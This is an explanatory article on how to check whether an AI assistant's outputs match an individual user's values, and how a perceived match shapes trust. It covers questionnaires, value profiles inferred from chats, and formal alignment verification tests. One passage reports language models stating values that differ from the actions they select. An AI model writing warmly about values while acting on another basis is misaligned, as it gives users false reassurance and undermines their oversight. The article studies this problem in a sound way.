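# Checking whether an AI's outputs match a user's values, and how a perceived match affects trust

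## What it means for an AI's output to match a user's values

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in line with what people consider important. Some research on it concerns whole societies, or future systems far more capable than today's. Much of it concerns a single user and a system that writes, recommends or acts on their behalf. That user needs a way to tell whether the system's outputs match their values, and a value check is any procedure or display that helps them do so. A check can wrongly convince the user that the outputs match, so anyone who builds or studies one has to distinguish perceived alignment from actual alignment.

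Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, describe a digital assistant that answers a user's email while she is away. A student writes to ask for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The assistant has the user's information and her past decisions. She values consistency and has turned down such requests before, so it sends a polite refusal in her name and cites her rules. But she would have said yes, because when the trouble is this severe, care for the student outweighs the rule.

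### Values, goals and preferences

To explain the error, Hegemann and colleagues use a hierarchy from McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of computer science research on the subject up to late 2023. Values, at the top, are things a person holds important across many situations and ranks against one another. The user in the example has at least two, consistency and care for her students. A goal is what she pursues in a particular setting to serve her values, such as treating this year's thesis students evenly. A preference is a ranking of particular options in a particular situation, such as refusing this request over granting it.

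Reasoning down this hierarchy is easier than reasoning up it. Suppose the user could score hardship from 0 to 10, and every student she has refused so far scored 4 or below. The rule "always refuse" fits her record, but so does "refuse up to 6, then grant", or the same rule with any other cut-off above 4. These rules give different answers only for scores above 4, such as a family emergency that scores, say, 8. More mild cases would not help the assistant choose between them. It would need to know that she values care as well as consistency, and roughly how much hardship it takes for care to outweigh consistency.

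The hierarchy is McKinlay and colleagues' interpretation of papers that a single reader had coded. They offer it because they found researchers using the three words interchangeably for what a system should align with. They also found reports of difficulty at every level, including that people state their preferences poorly and struggle to express their values without concrete examples. Asking users directly is therefore not an easy solution.

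In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment against a set of questions about what the researchers took values to be. In 79% of the papers, the researchers neither defined nor described values. They used preferences in place of values in 82% of the papers and principles in 9%. Yet they treated values as measurable in 90%.

The substitution follows from the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers from a model and pick one. Developers fit a reward function to these choices, that is, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and then adjust the model so that its answers earn high numbers. In a common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is

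1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward. Whatever moved the person to choose A enters only through the difference between two numbers. If raters compared a refusal and a grant for the thesis student, the data would hold which draft won, and nothing about consistency or care.

The review's figures warrant some caution, and "most papers" is probably a safer reading than 79%. Smart and colleagues built their sample from papers that cite four influential works on language models and human feedback, so preference methods were bound to be common in it. Pairs of annotators agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect). Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70%. The finding on preferences is firmer, with 86% agreement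 and a kappa of 0.47. Hegemann and colleagues, who cite both headline figures, add that these describe one sample, and that some evaluations do spell out moral criteria or tie their judgements to a taxonomy of human values.

Other critics object to substituting preferences for values at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of values. Care, for instance, includes an idea of what one owes a person in trouble, which a ranking of two drafts leaves out. Using a single reward number also assumes that all values trade off against each other on one scale, which may be false. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a system with the standards appropriate to its social role instead of the user's preferences. On that view, the assistant's mistake was perhaps to send such an important refusal without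 asking first, which a good secretary would not do.

This disagreement affects what a value check should test, since a system could meet the standards of its role and still depart from what its user wants. Preferences are still worth collecting, even if they shouldn't be treated as values. McKinlay and colleagues note that people find preferences easier to express than goals, and a choice between two drafts is evidence about the values behind it.

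### Actual and perceived alignment

Actual alignment is how well a system's behaviour fits what the user values, whatever the user believes about it. Perceived value alignment is how far the user believes, after seeing the system behave, that it shares or serves her values, goals and preferences. Hegemann and colleagues designed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to measure perception because users cannot see a system's internal objectives and can judge only what they observe. Four versions of the email case show that actual and perceived alignment can vary independently.

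| | The user thinks the assistant fits her values | The user thinks it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **It fits** | Justified confidence: the assistant grants the extension, and she reads the email and agrees with it. | False alarm: the assistant grants the extension, but she sees only a log entry, "made an exception to your deadline rule", and switches it off. |
| **It does not fit** | False reassurance: the assistant refuses the student, but she sees only a summary, "followed your rules on all requests", and leaves it running. | Justified doubt: the assistant refuses the student, and she reads the email and reverses the decision. |

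False alarms and false reassurance have different consequences. After a false alarm, the user loses a service that was working and goes back to answering her own mail. If she is falsely reassured, nothing prompts her to look again, so the error can repeat, and in this case it harms the student rather than her.

A questionnaire about perception can show which column of the table a case belongs in, but not which row. Choosing the row requires a separate estimate of actual alignment, which is hard to get. McKinlay and colleagues found that most evaluations in the research they reviewed relied on simulations or theoretical proofs, and that the field had no reliable baseline scenarios for comparing methods. Values also change with time and context. Even in the email example, the standard is a hypothetical decision, the one the user would have made if she had read the request herself. On a bad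 day she might have refused and later regretted it, and it is not obvious whether the assistant should match the refusal or the regret. Alignment is also a matter of degree, so where to draw the line between the two rows is partly a choice.

### Trust, reliance and adoption

Trust is a user's willingness to be vulnerable to a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the system's output, such as following its advice or keeping the text it suggests. Adoption is the decision to start or keep using a system. In the example, the user trusts the assistant if she is comfortable letting it write to students in her name. She relies on it when she lets its email go out without reading it, and she adopted it when she connected it to her inbox.

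One of these does not always lead to the next. People rely on systems they do not much trust when they are short of time or an employer requires it, and they decline help from systems they trust when they would rather do the work themselves. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to influence trust in intelligent machines, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust that people reported, but their behaviour did not match their reports. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should aim at behaviour, which is observable. That seems right for measurement, but behaviour has causes other than trust, so accepting a suggestion does not necessarily mean that a user trusts the system. Some researchers record both reported trust and behaviour. In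 *Study on effect of shared investing strategy on trust in AI*, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2019) had people rate their trust in an AI investment adviser and also counted how many of fifteen further decisions they handed over to it.

Institutions can also adopt an AI system without independent evidence that it is value-aligned. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament relied on Anthropic's claim that its training method, Constitutional AI, is value-aligned when it chose the company's language models to provide access to parliamentary archives. They say nobody had independently evaluated the method.

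More trust is not always better, which is why the literature has the notion of appropriate trust: trust that rises and falls with how well the system deserves it. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, give it a formal shape. They write the trust of a human h in an agent a as

T(h, a) = B_h(TW_a(h))

Here TW_a(h) is the agent's trustworthiness towards that human, and B_h is the human's belief about it. Trust is appropriate when that belief is correct, so that T(h, a) = TW_a(h). A person over-trusts an agent by letting it drive when it cannot, and under-trusts it by walking when it drives well. Over-trust tends to lead people to rely on a system too much, and under-trust to rely on it too little. Israelsen and Ahmed use the older terms misuse and disuse for these behaviours.

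Values enter TW_a(h) through h. Centeio Jorge and colleagues use a model from organisational research that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, where integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The same email assistant might therefore deserve the trust of a colleague who never makes exceptions, but not that of the user in the example. An assistant could also weigh care and consistency just as she does but lack ability, and send the reply to the wrong student. Even a correct belief that a system fits one's values therefore justifies only part of the trust one might place in it.

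The equation is hard to test because a trust score on a five-point scale and a system's rate of unwelcome decisions have no common unit. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that the right level of belief is difficult to formalise and measure. A more workable test is whether trust rises and falls with trustworthiness.

### The salient value similarity model

The usual explanation for why a perceived match in values leads to trust comes from research on how the public judges hazards such as nuclear power. Earle and Cvetkovich set it out in their 1995 book, *Social Trust*, as an alternative to the then dominant view that people trust an institution after weighing evidence that it is competent and responsible. They argued that a basic function of social trust is to reduce cognitive complexity. The older view conflicts with that function, because a citizen who had to assess a nuclear regulator's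 engineering record would be doing the work that trust is supposed to spare her.

Their alternative, the salient value similarity model, requires less of people. A person forms a view of the problem and of which aims matter in it. These aims are the salient values. She then uses what the institution has said and done to form an impression of which aims matter to the people in charge. She trusts them if the two sets of aims seem alike and distrusts them otherwise. Only values that bear on the case count, so a person who shares a regulator's concern for safety may trust its staff on a safety question even if she disagrees with them about everything else.

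Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) tested a causal version of the model on students at the University of Zürich in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*. They defined social trust as the willingness to rely on those responsible for managing technology, the environment, medicine or public safety (as reproduced by the records research project InterPARES Trust). They proposed that shared values produce this trust, which in turn raises the benefits people see in a technology and lowers the risks they see. The model accounted very well for how the students perceived pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener.

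A survey of this kind cannot establish the direction of influence, because people who already trust an agency may assume that it shares their values. In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) points out that most studies in the field are surveys that provide limited information about causes. He also concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group surveyed.

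Competence still matters to trust. *Impact of value similarity on social trust in medical students* (Kondo, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 658 people in and around Tokyo, most of whom had never been treated by a medical student. Trust in medical students was associated with both perceived ability and perceived value similarity. The original model did not fit the data well enough, so the researchers had to modify it.

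Researchers had several reasons to apply the model to machines. The typical user of an AI system, much like a citizen judging a nuclear regulator, cannot inspect how it works and has to rely on outward signs. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018), in *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust*, also observed that risk researchers had traced trust to ability, integrity and value similarity, while engineering studies of trust in AI had covered only ability and integrity. Trust has practical consequences too. In *Trust in Autonomous Cars*, Yokoi and Nakayachi cite its influence on whether people intend to adopt such cars. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, give the example of a client who puts cost-efficiency above aesthetics and will probably trust an architect more if the architect has shown the same concern. They hypothesised that the same would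 hold for an AI agent. Experimenters have since tested this by setting an agent's apparent values and asking people how much they trust it.

A machine may have no values to share with its user. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory many of these researchers use, treats values as beliefs closely linked to emotions, and it is doubtful at best that an email assistant has such beliefs. Mehrotra and colleagues raise this question and respond that researchers increasingly try to build values into AI systems. Those efforts show what designers want, but not whether the resulting systems hold values in anything like the human sense.

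One reply is to use "values" in a less demanding sense. Smart and colleagues quote Huang and colleagues, who treat an AI system's values as "operational priorities" that influence which outputs it produces. In that sense the email assistant did rank precedent above hardship, and a user can compare that ranking with her own. Smart and colleagues also quote Mazeika and colleagues, who found that the more capable a language model is, the more closely its choices fit a coherent utility function, meaning a single scoring of outcomes that the choices maximise. Smart and colleagues ask why this should surprise anyone, given how developers train the models. For a value check, the ranking's origin matters less than whether the ranking is stable enough to compare.

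Another possible answer is that the model describes what the truster believes, and people do form such beliefs about machines. Israelsen and Ahmed list several studies in which people came to trust autonomous systems. Some philosophers would call this mere reliance, because they reserve trust for beings that others can hold responsible. That dispute is partly about terminology, and the choice of term doesn't change how people in these studies behaved or what they answered.

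Neither reply shows that the trust is deserved. Among people, shared values are a reason for trust because they guide conduct in situations nobody has discussed beforehand. An AI system, however, can produce the right words about values and choose its actions on some other basis. Hegemann and colleagues cite ValueActionLens, an evaluation that found discrepancies between the values language models state and the actions they select. An assistant with that fault might write warmly about students' welfare and then refuse the extension, and a user who had read only that statement would have mistaken it for a match in values.

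## Recording what a user values

Detecting when an assistant writes about care but acts on precedent requires a record of the user's values that is independent of the assistant's own statements. Researchers can ask users to fill in a standard questionnaire, describe their values in their own words, or choose between options. They can also infer the values from the user's past conversations.

### Standard questionnaires

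The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures ten basic values from Schwartz's theory, in four groups. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, usually on a six-point scale. One item for conformity reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the format is indirect because people who have no abstract idea of their own values can still recognise them in someone else.

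| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking rules), tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion) |
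| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one often deals with), universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and for nature) |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values serve compatible goals, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

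According to Schwartz, 90% of respondents finish the revised 57-item version of the questionnaire in four to eight minutes and a 21-item version in two to five. The shorter version is less reliable, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.57 against 0.77 for the longer one. Cronbach's alpha measures how well answers to items about the same value agree, with 1 being perfect. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* offers forms with 10 and 20 items, which reproduced the correlations of a 40-item version in a sample of about 29,000 people. But the 10-item form has only one item per value, so misreading a single sentence is enough to get a value wrong.

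A fixed list also misses what is particular to one person. The thesis supervisor from the email example values consistency, which a questionnaire might record as conformity (she keeps to rules) or universalism (she wants everyone treated justly), but no item covers treating this year's students alike. A questionnaire is the best choice when a designer needs to compare several people or systems on the same scale, or when the user is new and has left no other evidence.

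*EVALUESTEER* (2025), which tests whether reward models adapt to individual users, builds profiles from ten questions in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The questions place a person on two dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression, which account for 70–75% of the variance between countries. They suit a product with users in many countries, but are much less useful for telling apart two colleagues in one department, who could get the same scores and still disagree about every request for an extension.

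### Turning ratings into priorities

The score for a value is the average rating of its items. Scorers first have to check which way the scale runs. In the version that the German social science institute GESIS documents, 1 means "very much like me", so a low score means the value is important to the respondent.

Suppose the supervisor and two colleagues fill in a made-up questionnaire with two items for each of four values. A rating of 6 means "very much like me". Each cell shows the two ratings and their average.

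| | Supervisor | Colleague A | Colleague B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 5 → 5.5 | 4, 4 → 4.0 | 5, 4 → 4.5 |
| Conformity | 5, 5 → 5.0 | 4, 3 → 3.5 | 6, 5 → 5.5 |
| Self-direction | 5, 4 → 4.5 | 3, 3 → 3.0 | 5, 5 → 5.0 |
| Power | 3, 3 → 3.0 | 2, 1 → 1.5 | 3, 3 → 3.0 |
| Person's own average | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Centred scores, in the same order | +1.0, +0.5, 0, −1.5 | +1.0, +0.5, 0, −1.5 | 0, +1.0, +0.5, −1.5 |

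The differences between the supervisor's raw scores and A's add up to 6 points, compared with only 2 for B. Yet A has the same priorities as the supervisor and just rates everything lower, while B ranks rules above care. Centring the scores, which means subtracting each person's own average, removes the effect of rating everything higher or lower. The distance to A then falls to 0, while the distance to B stays at 2. Schwartz recommends using relative priorities in most cases because what people do depends on trade-offs between values.

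Centring also discards information. Centred scores always sum to zero, so they cannot show whether A cares less about all four values than the supervisor does. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016) therefore specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not. Centring does not help with someone who answers 3 or 4 to everything either, because her profile will be nearly flat whatever she values.

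### Statements and choices

A user can also write down her values. A statement such as "I keep to my deadlines, but a family emergency comes first" takes a minute to write and includes an exception that no questionnaire score could express. But such exceptions are hard to think of beforehand, so a written statement tends to cover the values its writer has already had reason to think about. It also has no scale, and someone has to interpret it before comparing it with anything.

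Users can read and correct a written statement of their values. *SteerEval* (2026) describes this as the main intended benefit of recommender systems that work from plain-language profiles. Software writes most of those profiles from reviews or past activity. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), language models wrote profiles from a person's earlier ratings. The profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information in those ratings, more than demographic details provided. The researchers left the question of whether people feel well represented by such profiles to later work. A written statement suits a user who will look after her own assistant and whose exceptions matter more than comparison with other people.

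Asking a user to choose between values forces a trade-off that ratings let them avoid. The supervisor can rate both care and consistency at 6. Mehrotra and colleagues found such ties when scoring their participants' questionnaires, and resolved them by asking which of two tied values mattered more. Ranking all ten values this way could take 22 well-chosen questions, compared with 45 for asking about every pair. The ranking does not show how much more one value matters than another, so it cannot distinguish a supervisor who puts care slightly ahead of rules from one who would never refuse anybody. Choices between concrete drafts are more realistic, and machine learning researchers fit reward functions to them, but a user may pick a draft only for its tone. Asking for choices works best when the designer already knows which values are likely to conflict.

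### Inference from conversations

Inferring values from what a user has already written takes the least effort from her, provided she has written enough. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a system that reads exported chat histories and produces a separate value profile for each of a person's relationships. It splits each history wherever two hours pass without a message. A language model then rates each stretch of conversation from 1 to 5 on the ten Schwartz values, or marks a value "no data". The system averages the ratings, weighting the most informative conversations five times as heavily as the least informative. In pilot tests without the "no data" option, models gave low scores to values that had not come up.

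Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat histories. From the value ratings alone, the system matched held-out conversations to the right relationship 36.8% of the time, against 23.0% by chance. Before seeing any results, participants also judged in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. Excluding neutral answers, their judgments matched the system's 71.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. Koo and colleagues asked mainly about the largest differences the system found, so agreement on subtler ones could well be lower.

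The participants also explained what the text had missed. Several had their important conversations by phone or in person. The model took a joke between one man and his mother literally and gave him a lower score for universalism. Another participant said he valued achievement far more than his chats showed. Koo and colleagues do not count that last case as an error, since they set out to measure the values a person expresses in a relationship, not her values in general. A check that needs a user's general values should not assume they are the same as those she expresses in one relationship. The supervisor's sent mail, for instance, would show many refusals and perhaps none of the phone calls in which she was kind about them.

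Inferring values from a user's written record saves effort but reduces privacy, both for the user and for the people they conversed with, who did not consent. It is a reasonable choice for a user who has a long record and is willing to check the results against it.

### The Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) compared a questionnaire with an inferred profile and asked people what they thought of both. They recruited 20 participants in their twenties, with 15 cultural identities between them, through personal and professional networks. For about a month, the participants chatted with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to talk like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each and also filled in the 57-item questionnaire. They then went through the three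 stages of the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit in a long interview.

In the first stage, participants explored a graph of the topics a model had extracted from their chats. There were about 110 topics per person, sorted into areas of life such as work and leisure and linked to the messages they came from. Participants rated the graph's accuracy 3.95 out of 5 on average. One woman pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the system's impression of her would come only from her job.

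In the second stage, embodiment, a model answered five questions as if it were the participant. One was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and the other three were personal questions the participant would ask a potential friend. For each question, participants rated four unlabelled answers from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6. On the personal questions, answers based on the chats averaged 4.83, those based on the questionnaire scores 4.62, and those based on opposite values 2.27. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.70, apparently because they were agreeable and general, so a middling "like me" rating is weak evidence of a match. The ratings also don't separate what an answer said from how it sounded.

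The main comparison came in the third stage, explanation, where the model filled in the questionnaire on each participant's behalf, using only the chats. Participants compared charts of their self-reported profile and the model's version without knowing which was which, then read the model's reasoning for every item. The AI's value scores correlated moderately with the self-reports (Spearman's ρ of about 0.58, where 1 means the same order). Its ratings were identical to the participants' 30.1% of the time and within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure overstates the agreement, since two people answering at random on a six-point scale would land within one point of each other 44% of the time.

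The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, and its ratings for the three items about wealth contradicted each other. It once used a participant's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about being rich. It also took silence on a topic as a sign of indifference, an error that the "no data" option in *Value Faces* guards against. One man had rated the security of his country 5, but the model rated it 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading that explanation, he began to agree with the model.

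By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, while only 7 agreed that it can have them. Some of the 13 may have already held that view before the study.

Five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's chart to the one based on their own answers. The AI's chart may have captured something true that the questionnaire missed. One of the five found that she had misread some of the questions, and another said that Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of a scale. A third liked the AI's answers best on items where he had thought "it depends". The misreading is the strongest evidence of the three, because anyone can check it against the wording of the questions. But it shows only that her questionnaire answers were partly wrong, not that the model could describe her values better than she could.

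The AI's account may also have changed how the participants saw themselves, and for some of them it certainly did. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report that several people found the item-by-item reasoning so persuasive that they revised their view of themselves on the spot. They call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. But the participants chose between the charts before they read that reasoning, so it cannot have produced the five preferences. Any influence on the choice would have to come from the earlier stages, when they saw the graph and its explanations and heard the model speak for them.

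Chance could also explain why five participants picked the AI's chart. If ten of the 20 recognised their own chart and the other ten guessed, about five would pick the AI's. The sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations. It would have helped to have the five retake the questionnaire some weeks later without seeing the AI's version. For now, the result is a good reason to let users review their questionnaire answers, but it does little to justify replacing them with a model's.

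### Whether a stored profile goes stale

Every method so far assumes that users have stable values to record. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), who ran workshops on correcting AI systems during use, dispute this in *Co-Constructing Alignment*. They argue that values are situated, meaning that context, experience and local norms shape them, and that people work out which values matter when a system does something that feels wrong. The supervisor, for example, may not have known that hardship could outweigh her rule until she saw the refusal sent in her name.

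There is evidence that the values a person expresses change with their circumstances. One participant in the *Value Faces* study led one group project and was an ordinary member of another. His messages expressed power more and benevolence less in the project he led, and power rose over the term as he took charge. Larger upheavals, such as war, have larger effects. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, tested a new 20-item questionnaire on a small group that included Ukrainian refugees. Several of the refugees asked whether they should describe themselves before or after the war, so the researchers added the word "now" to the instructions.

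Schwartz accepts part of the objection. He holds that priorities in a given situation may vary around a person's general ones, and that researchers can reword the instructions to measure values at work or in the family. So a general profile can be sound and still need adjusting to the case. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, do this with a simple product,

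s = u × r

where u is the user's centred score for a value and r is how relevant a language model judges that value to the request (0, 0.5 or 1). The system then gives the answering model the two values with the highest s, along with any relevant ones the user ranks low. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in order, the values expressed in the answers correlated 0.37 with the users' profiles, against 0.29 when the model received the whole profile and 0.13 when it received nothing. Human readers noticed less of a change. They rated the presence of the chosen values at 4.62 out of 6, up from 4.44 in answers with no personalisation.

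For the thesis request, benevolence would score 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 and conformity 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which favours granting the extension. She would refuse a milder request, but if both values were fully relevant to it, the scores would still favour granting the extension, because the profile leaves out her threshold for hardship.

Users can revise a profile that has become outdated. Retaking a questionnaire takes a few minutes, and after reversing the refusal, the supervisor could add a line about family emergencies to a written statement. Revision covers much of what Arzberger and colleagues describe, because she can record what she works out while using the AI, but she has to notice the error first.

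A system that revised the profile on its own after every exchange might record a bad week as a change of character, or persuade the user to accept the values it had inferred, as nearly happened with the man and his country's security. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that advice fitted to a person's values is probably more persuasive, so a profile is also useful to anyone who wants to influence that person. They say a profile should be used only with the user's informed, revocable consent. It seems sensible to date each entry, keep the earlier versions, and change nothing until the user has seen the evidence and agreed.

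## Testing an agent's values with a small set of questions

It would take too long to check a system's behaviour against a record of a user's values by watching it handle every kind of request, and some of its mistakes would do harm before anyone noticed them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a check more like a "driver's test". The tester prepares one short set of questions from a person's values and can give it to any agent, which passes if it answers every question as the person would.

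### What the test has to establish

Brown and colleagues represent a person's values as a reward function that multiplies each feature of a situation by a weight and adds up the results:

R(s) = w1·φ1(s) + w2·φ2(s) + ... + wk·φk(s)

Here s is a situation, each φ(s) measures one feature of it, such as hours saved, and each w sets how much that feature counts and whether for or against. This is a narrower idea of a value than the one behind Schwartz's questionnaires. The weights apply to measurable outcomes and rely on the single scale that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question.

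A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. To judge one, add up the rewards it can expect from a given situation onwards, counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. Let V*(s) be the highest total that any policy could expect from s, and V_agent(s) the total that the agent's policy would bring, both by the person's own reward function. The agent is ε-aligned if

V*(s) − V_agent(s) ≤ ε for every s

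The largest loss the person will accept is ε, and alignment is exact when ε is 0. The condition covers every situation, so an agent can't make up for a bad decision in one situation with good decisions in others. An email assistant that handled a hundred ordinary requests well but refused the student with the family emergency would not be ε-aligned if the loss from that refusal were greater than ε.

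A test can pass a misaligned agent or fail an aligned one. The designer sets a maximum rate for each error and looks for the smallest set of questions that stays within both limits. The same set has to work for every agent that might take the test.

A few answers can establish whether an agent's values match the user's only if they reveal how the agent would act in other situations. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it has its own reward function and always takes an action with the highest expected total reward under that function. Each answer then narrows down the weights in this function, which determine what the agent would do in situations the questions didn't cover.

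### Which weights count as aligned

One could collect every reward function under which the user's ideal policy is optimal. Brown and colleagues call this the consistent reward set and trace it to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Other policies may also be optimal under a reward function in this set, so an agent with that reward function might not act as the user wants. For example, a reward function with all its weights at zero belongs to the set because it makes every policy optimal.

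The aligned reward set leaves such agents out. It contains only those reward functions whose optimal policies are all optimal for the user too. If OPT(R) stands for all the policies that are optimal under the user's reward function R, and R′ is the agent's reward function, the condition is

OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)

Suppose, for example, that the thesis supervisor is choosing add-on services for her email assistant. Each service saves her some hours a week and lets some outside companies read her mail, so the features are time saved and privacy lost. Her weights are (1, −2), so one more company reading her mail is as bad as losing two hours a week. If an agent puts weight 1 on time and weight p on privacy, p must satisfy an inequality for each of her choices that the agent is to match.

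| Services offered | Her scores | Her choice | The agent agrees if |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) or (2, 0) | 3 and 2 | (5, 1) | 5 + p > 2, so p > −3 |
| (1, 1) or (4, 3) | −1 and −2 | (1, 1) | 1 + p > 4 + 3p, so p < −1.5 |
| (6, 1) or (1, 0) | 4 and 1 | (6, 1) | 6 + p > 1, so p > −5 |

We can fix the weight on time at 1 because multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no choice, and no agent with a zero or negative weight on time could match her first two choices. Those two choices require p to be between −3 and −1.5. An agent with weights (1, −2.5) passes, even though its weights differ from hers. An agent with weights (1, −1) gives privacy too little weight and picks (4, 3) over (1, 1), while one with weights (1, −4) gives it too much and picks (2, 0) over (5, 1).

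The tester can drop the question offering (6, 1) against (1, 0) without letting any extra agents pass, because any p above −3 is also above −5. Brown and colleagues automate this step with linear programming. They go through the questions one at a time and discard any whose answer is already guaranteed by the remaining inequalities.

The inequalities have to be strict. An agent with weights (1, −3) scores both (5, 1) and (2, 0) at 2, so it might pick either, and an indifferent agent with weights (0, 0) might pick anything. Both agents would pass if the test used "at least as good as" instead of "better than", because it would then check only for membership in the consistent reward set.

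The supervisor's tolerance for losses affects which questions belong in the test. Choosing (2, 0) over (5, 1), or (4, 3) over (1, 1), loses her 1 point, while choosing (1, 0) over (6, 1) loses her 3. If she accepted losses of up to 2, the tester would have to remove the first two questions, because an agent she finds acceptable could get them wrong. The third question, which was redundant before, would then be the only one left. For this reason, Brown and colleagues remove low-stakes questions before they look for redundant ones.

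The same reasoning works when actions have consequences over many steps. The tester compares the expected feature totals after a good action with those after a bad one, assuming the agent follows the user's policy afterwards. If the agent's weights favour the good action in every such pair, no single departure from the user's policy would improve the agent's weighted total. By a standard theorem, the user's policy is then optimal for the agent too. Since every bad action is strictly worse by the agent's weights, none of the agent's optimal policies includes one.

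This condition is sufficient for alignment but not necessary. If the user has no preference between two good actions, an agent that always takes one of them is aligned, yet it could fail a question that asks it to compare the other with a bad action.

### Four kinds of question, and a fifth that falls short

Brown and colleagues prove in their first theorem that a tester can verify exact alignment efficiently if the agent is rational, shares the user's features, and can answer any one of four kinds of question.

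| What the tester asks for | How the answer settles alignment | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's weights | The tester checks the inequalities directly | 1 |
| The reward the agent assigns to particular situations | The tester solves equations for the weights | At most k |
| The total reward the agent expects from situations and actions | The tester works back to the rewards, then to the weights | At most k(d + 1) |
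| Which of two courses of action the agent prefers | The tester compares each answer with the user's | Grows with the logarithm of the precision wanted |

In the add-on example, if an agent scores (2, 0) at 2 and (5, 1) at 2.5, its weights must be 1 on time and −2.5 on privacy.

Often a tester can only watch what an agent does. Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester knows nothing else about the agent, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. For example, an agent that chooses at random between two options will get ten questions right about once in 1,024 attempts. Brown and colleagues offer shortcuts for this case, which select revealing situations and check whether the user would accept the agent's action in each.

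They tested these methods in gridworlds, simple maps on which an agent moves from square to square. On one map, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step on land, and loses 50 for each step in water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any rational agent on this map. It must prefer reaching the goal to taking more steps on land, and prefer steps on land to steps in water. In larger trials with random maps and 50 misaligned agents, asking agents for their weights or for their preferences between routes identified every agent correctly.

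The shortcuts that relied on actions alone sometimes passed a misaligned agent. Asking about every situation in which a mistake would have serious consequences took the most questions. The number of questions also grew with the size of the map, even when the reward function stayed equally simple. A shortcut that asked only about the situations that produce the non-redundant inequalities avoided much of this growth. This result is encouraging for personal assistants, which face a wide variety of requests but may need to weigh only a few things for a given user.

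### When neither side can state its values

The supervisor is unlikely to know that her weight on privacy is −2, but she can say which of two services she would choose. Software can learn a reward function from such choices, usually by searching for the weights that make them most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier.

With weights of (1, −2), the formula gives each of her first two choices a probability of 0.73, or 0.53 for the pair. With (1, −2.5), the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.88, or 0.55 for the pair, so the wrong weights fit slightly better than the right ones. Two choices are too few to tell the two sets of weights apart, so it is safer to keep a range of plausible weights than a single best guess.

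Brown and colleagues build such a test in their most realistic setting, where both the person and the agent can only state preferences. Software asks the person to compare pairs of options and estimates a distribution over her weights. It then removes repeated questions, questions whose options differ in value by less than ε under the average weights, and redundant questions. The remaining questions form the test, and the person's answers are the answer key.

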